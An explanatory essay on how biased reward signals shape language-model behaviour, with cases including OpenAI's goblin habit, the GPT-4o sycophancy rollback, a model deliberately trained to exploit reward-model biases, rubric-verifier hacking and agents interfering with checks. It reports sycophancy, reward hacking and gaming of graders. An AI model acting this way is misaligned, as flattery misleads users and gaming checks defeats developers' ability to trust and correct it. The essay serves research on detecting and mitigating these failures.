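Outsiders rarely learn how a bias in an AI lab's private reward signal affected a product. One exception is *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

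OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many examples in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, some of which earlier models had probably written. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

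The case is good evidence that a narrow reward can change behaviour outside the setting where developers apply it, and that the change may persist after they remove the reward. It is weaker evidence about learned reward models, because OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and does not say whether it was a network trained on human comparisons or a language model grading against a description of the personality. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how strong the preference was. Nobody reports adding the creature words to a response or removing them to see how the reward changed, so the reward may have partly favoured playful writing in general. Some of that preference was intended, because the personality was meant to be playful.

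The audit only compared the scores of outputs for the same task, word by word. It needs no access to activations, and a developer could run it on every reward before training begins.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o had caused a more serious problem by making the model sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

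The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

This can happen even when the primary reward has no fault. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction one point above flattery, and the feedback reward scores flattery two points above the correction. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery leads by 0.2. Auditing each reward separately would not reveal the switch, so developers need to audit the weighted total that the policy will receive.

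The tests before launch also missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. The user test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval, which the new reward also encouraged. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

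This case supports the conclusions that direct user feedback can favour sycophancy and that a different reward can restrain it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are more likely to reward agreement when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. This might explain the effect of user feedback, since thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. But OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the feedback reward contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also did not say whether it trained a reward model on the ratings.

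### A model taught about reward model biases

In both OpenAI cases, training rewarded a habit and the habit spread. A policy might also learn, more generally, to do whatever it expects a reward model to favour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced such a model at Anthropic.

Researchers invented 52 reward model biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained a language model on synthetic documents that described these biases as real. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. Afterward it also exploited the other five much more often, although no training had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new biases described in a news article in the prompt.

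*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found the same generalisation in Llama 3.3 70B after DPO. The model generalised less well when it was fine-tuned only on high-reward examples.

These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it arises in ordinary training. The researchers stated the biases outright in the training documents and rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence from a less artificial setting. It examined checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly favoured what it believed the grader preferred over what other authorities preferred.

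An auditor may need to do more than clear a reward model of every bias seen so far in a policy's outputs. A policy that has learned to look for what the reward model favours could start to exploit a bias that has not yet appeared.

### Rubrics

Some developers replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers can read and change a rubric, unlike the 4,096 weights of a reward head.

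A policy can still exploit the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, they counted the criteria that the verifier had newly credited but that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected.

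| Verifier | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medical | The same, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weak verifier scored highest on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the policy was still improving when training ended. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response covered only one part.

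A better verifier does not help if the rubric leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that even with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less concise and less factually correct.

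The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a particular fact or a suggestion to see a doctor. A longer answer has more chances to include each item, and little in the rubric penalized padding or errors. The rubric therefore in effect recreated a length bias, although no criterion mentioned length. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this link is a correlation, and the judges without the rubric may have had their own biases.

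In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases to test when a policy would begin exploiting them. They added 0.5 points to a language model judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen cue, such as self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, a policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

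Biases took hold sooner when their cue already tended to accompany good answers. This pattern is tentative, with only six cases, but it is plausible because training that rewards good answers then also makes the cue more common. In the two settings without hacking, the bias was present but the policy did not exploit it during the run. A short trial run that shows no hacking is therefore weak evidence that a longer one won't.

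### Rewards built from a constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a much broader rubric from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public statement of how Claude should behave. The rubric has 329 items, and they used 89 in their experiments. They had language models rank responses with the constitution as a guide, then fitted a weight for each item to predict the rankings.

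When Gemma 3 12B supplied the rankings, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy, so the written principle did not keep the bias out of the labels. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Because the bias appeared as a single number with the wrong sign, the researchers could see it and replace it with a penalty. After that change, trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether users said they liked it. The improvement also held for arguments, which were absent from training.

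A rubric can also stop a reward model from learning a bias that the rubric's items can't express. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this preference and passed it on to the policies. The rubric-based ones mostly did not, because their item on discrimination records whether a response treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits.

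In these experiments, the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed set and fine-tuned on it, which is weaker optimisation than the kind that most often exposes a flawed reward. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation could lead to reward hacking, and that a policy could exploit behaviours missing from the rubric. The scores are also noisy. Some sycophancy remained even under large penalties, partly because the grader sometimes failed to recognise it.

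### Rewards a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer in place of a reward model, which removes most of the opportunity for a model to raise its score through style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a helpfulness reward model, along with worse performance on complex reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained reasoning with rule-based rewards and added preference reward models only in a later stage.

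Checkable rewards can also be exploited. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that checking only the final answer gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. In agentic tasks, a model may also interfere with the check itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares its base model but was trained mainly through reinforcement learning. The two models differ in all their training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning is associated with the higher rate but may not be its cause.

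The larger limitation is still that programs can't check many qualities, such as whether advice to a grieving person is kind or whether an essay is persuasive.

### The case for continued reliance

Every substitute for a reward model is also imperfect, and some evidence suggests that developers can limit a reward model's faults. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so moderate optimisation helped. Corrections outscored agreement on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, and at OpenAI the primary reward seems to have restrained sycophancy.

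A drift penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the score. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early, since the gold score after the policy had moved a given distance was no better with the penalty than without it. Removing the penalty can still be harmful. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training that replaced it with a reward for varied output. One model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised badly, while two others moved about as far without an immediate collapse. The safe distance may therefore differ between models.

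Fresh human labels address a different weakness. As a policy changes, it produces responses unlike those in the original preference pairs, so the reward model has to extrapolate. New human comparisons of the policy's current responses show where the reward model scores them wrongly. These comparisons help most when raters can check the claims in the responses and, if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, when the raters did not write the prompts themselves.

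Repeated audits during training can catch a bias as it spreads. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one design, in which a stronger judge from a different model family grades the policy's responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise and the stronger judge's do not, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or hide this divergence. That is true of a constant error, such as always scoring half a point too high, but not of a bias toward long answers. If both judges have that bias, both scores will rise as the answers get longer.

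Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the reward during training. A language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, benchmark results improved for longer and ended higher. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, which suggests that repairing the reward model once before training the policy is not enough.

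### Matching the evidence to the use

Nobody has tested how much audit evidence is enough for each use of a reward model, so the scheme below is an inference from the experiments and cases described so far. Under it, the evidence should become stronger as optimisation increases and as mistakes become harder to undo.

| Use of the score | Evidence to require first | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|
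| Filtering training data once, with a few responses per prompt | Accuracy on the relevant kinds of prompt; editing tests for known cues | Compare how common each cue is before and after filtering; have people read a sample |
| Best-of-N for users | The same, plus tests among responses to one prompt at the planned N | Independent judgement of the picks; a limit on N |
| Short reinforcement learning with a drift penalty | The same, plus an automatic search for unknown biases, an audit of the combined reward and a trial run | Independent quality scores at regular checkpoints; a rule for stopping |
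| Long reinforcement learning | The same, plus trial runs from several starting models and a check of the highest-scoring responses | Fresh human labels, repeated searches for new habits and authority to halt training |

Filtering comes first because it applies little pressure and leaves a dataset that people can inspect, but it can do harm if developers repeat it. In the compliment example, suppose a developer picks the best of four responses, retrains the model to use compliments as often as the picks do, and repeats the process. If the spread of quality stays the same, compliments go from 20% of responses to 42% after three rounds, the same share as in a single best-of-16 selection. Developers should count all the rounds, including those that produced the data for earlier models. The goblin case suggests that a habit can pass from one generation to the next in this way.

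Best-of-N does not change the model's weights, so a developer can stop using it at once. The main risk comes from a large N. An audit at N = 4 gives little evidence about N = 256, where nearly every selected response is a rare, high-scoring one.

Developers need to do a trial run of reinforcement learning because tests on fixed responses cannot show which cues a policy will learn to exploit, including any that replace a cue the developers have removed. The trial should use at least the optimisation strength planned for the real run. Developers should choose the stopping rule in advance. For example, they might stop when the reward keeps rising but independently measured quality has not improved for several checkpoints, or when a cue has doubled in frequency without a good reason.

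For long runs, developers should use checkable rewards where these cover the task and use the reward model only for the remaining qualities. They should read the highest-scoring responses as well as a random sample, because the highest-scoring ones have the most influence when the penalty is weak. Interpretability evidence, such as a probe that finds a length feature, can help explain a failure however much developers rely on the reward model, but it should not replace a trial run.

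The evidence required should also rise with the stakes. Little evidence may be enough for a reward model that gives high scores to recipes with too many bullet points. With the same amount of optimisation, a developer needs much more evidence before using a reward model that sometimes scores agreement above correction to train a model that gives medical advice. If a developer cannot produce the evidence for a planned use, it makes sense to rely on the reward model less, for example by using it to filter data for people to review, until the missing tests are done.
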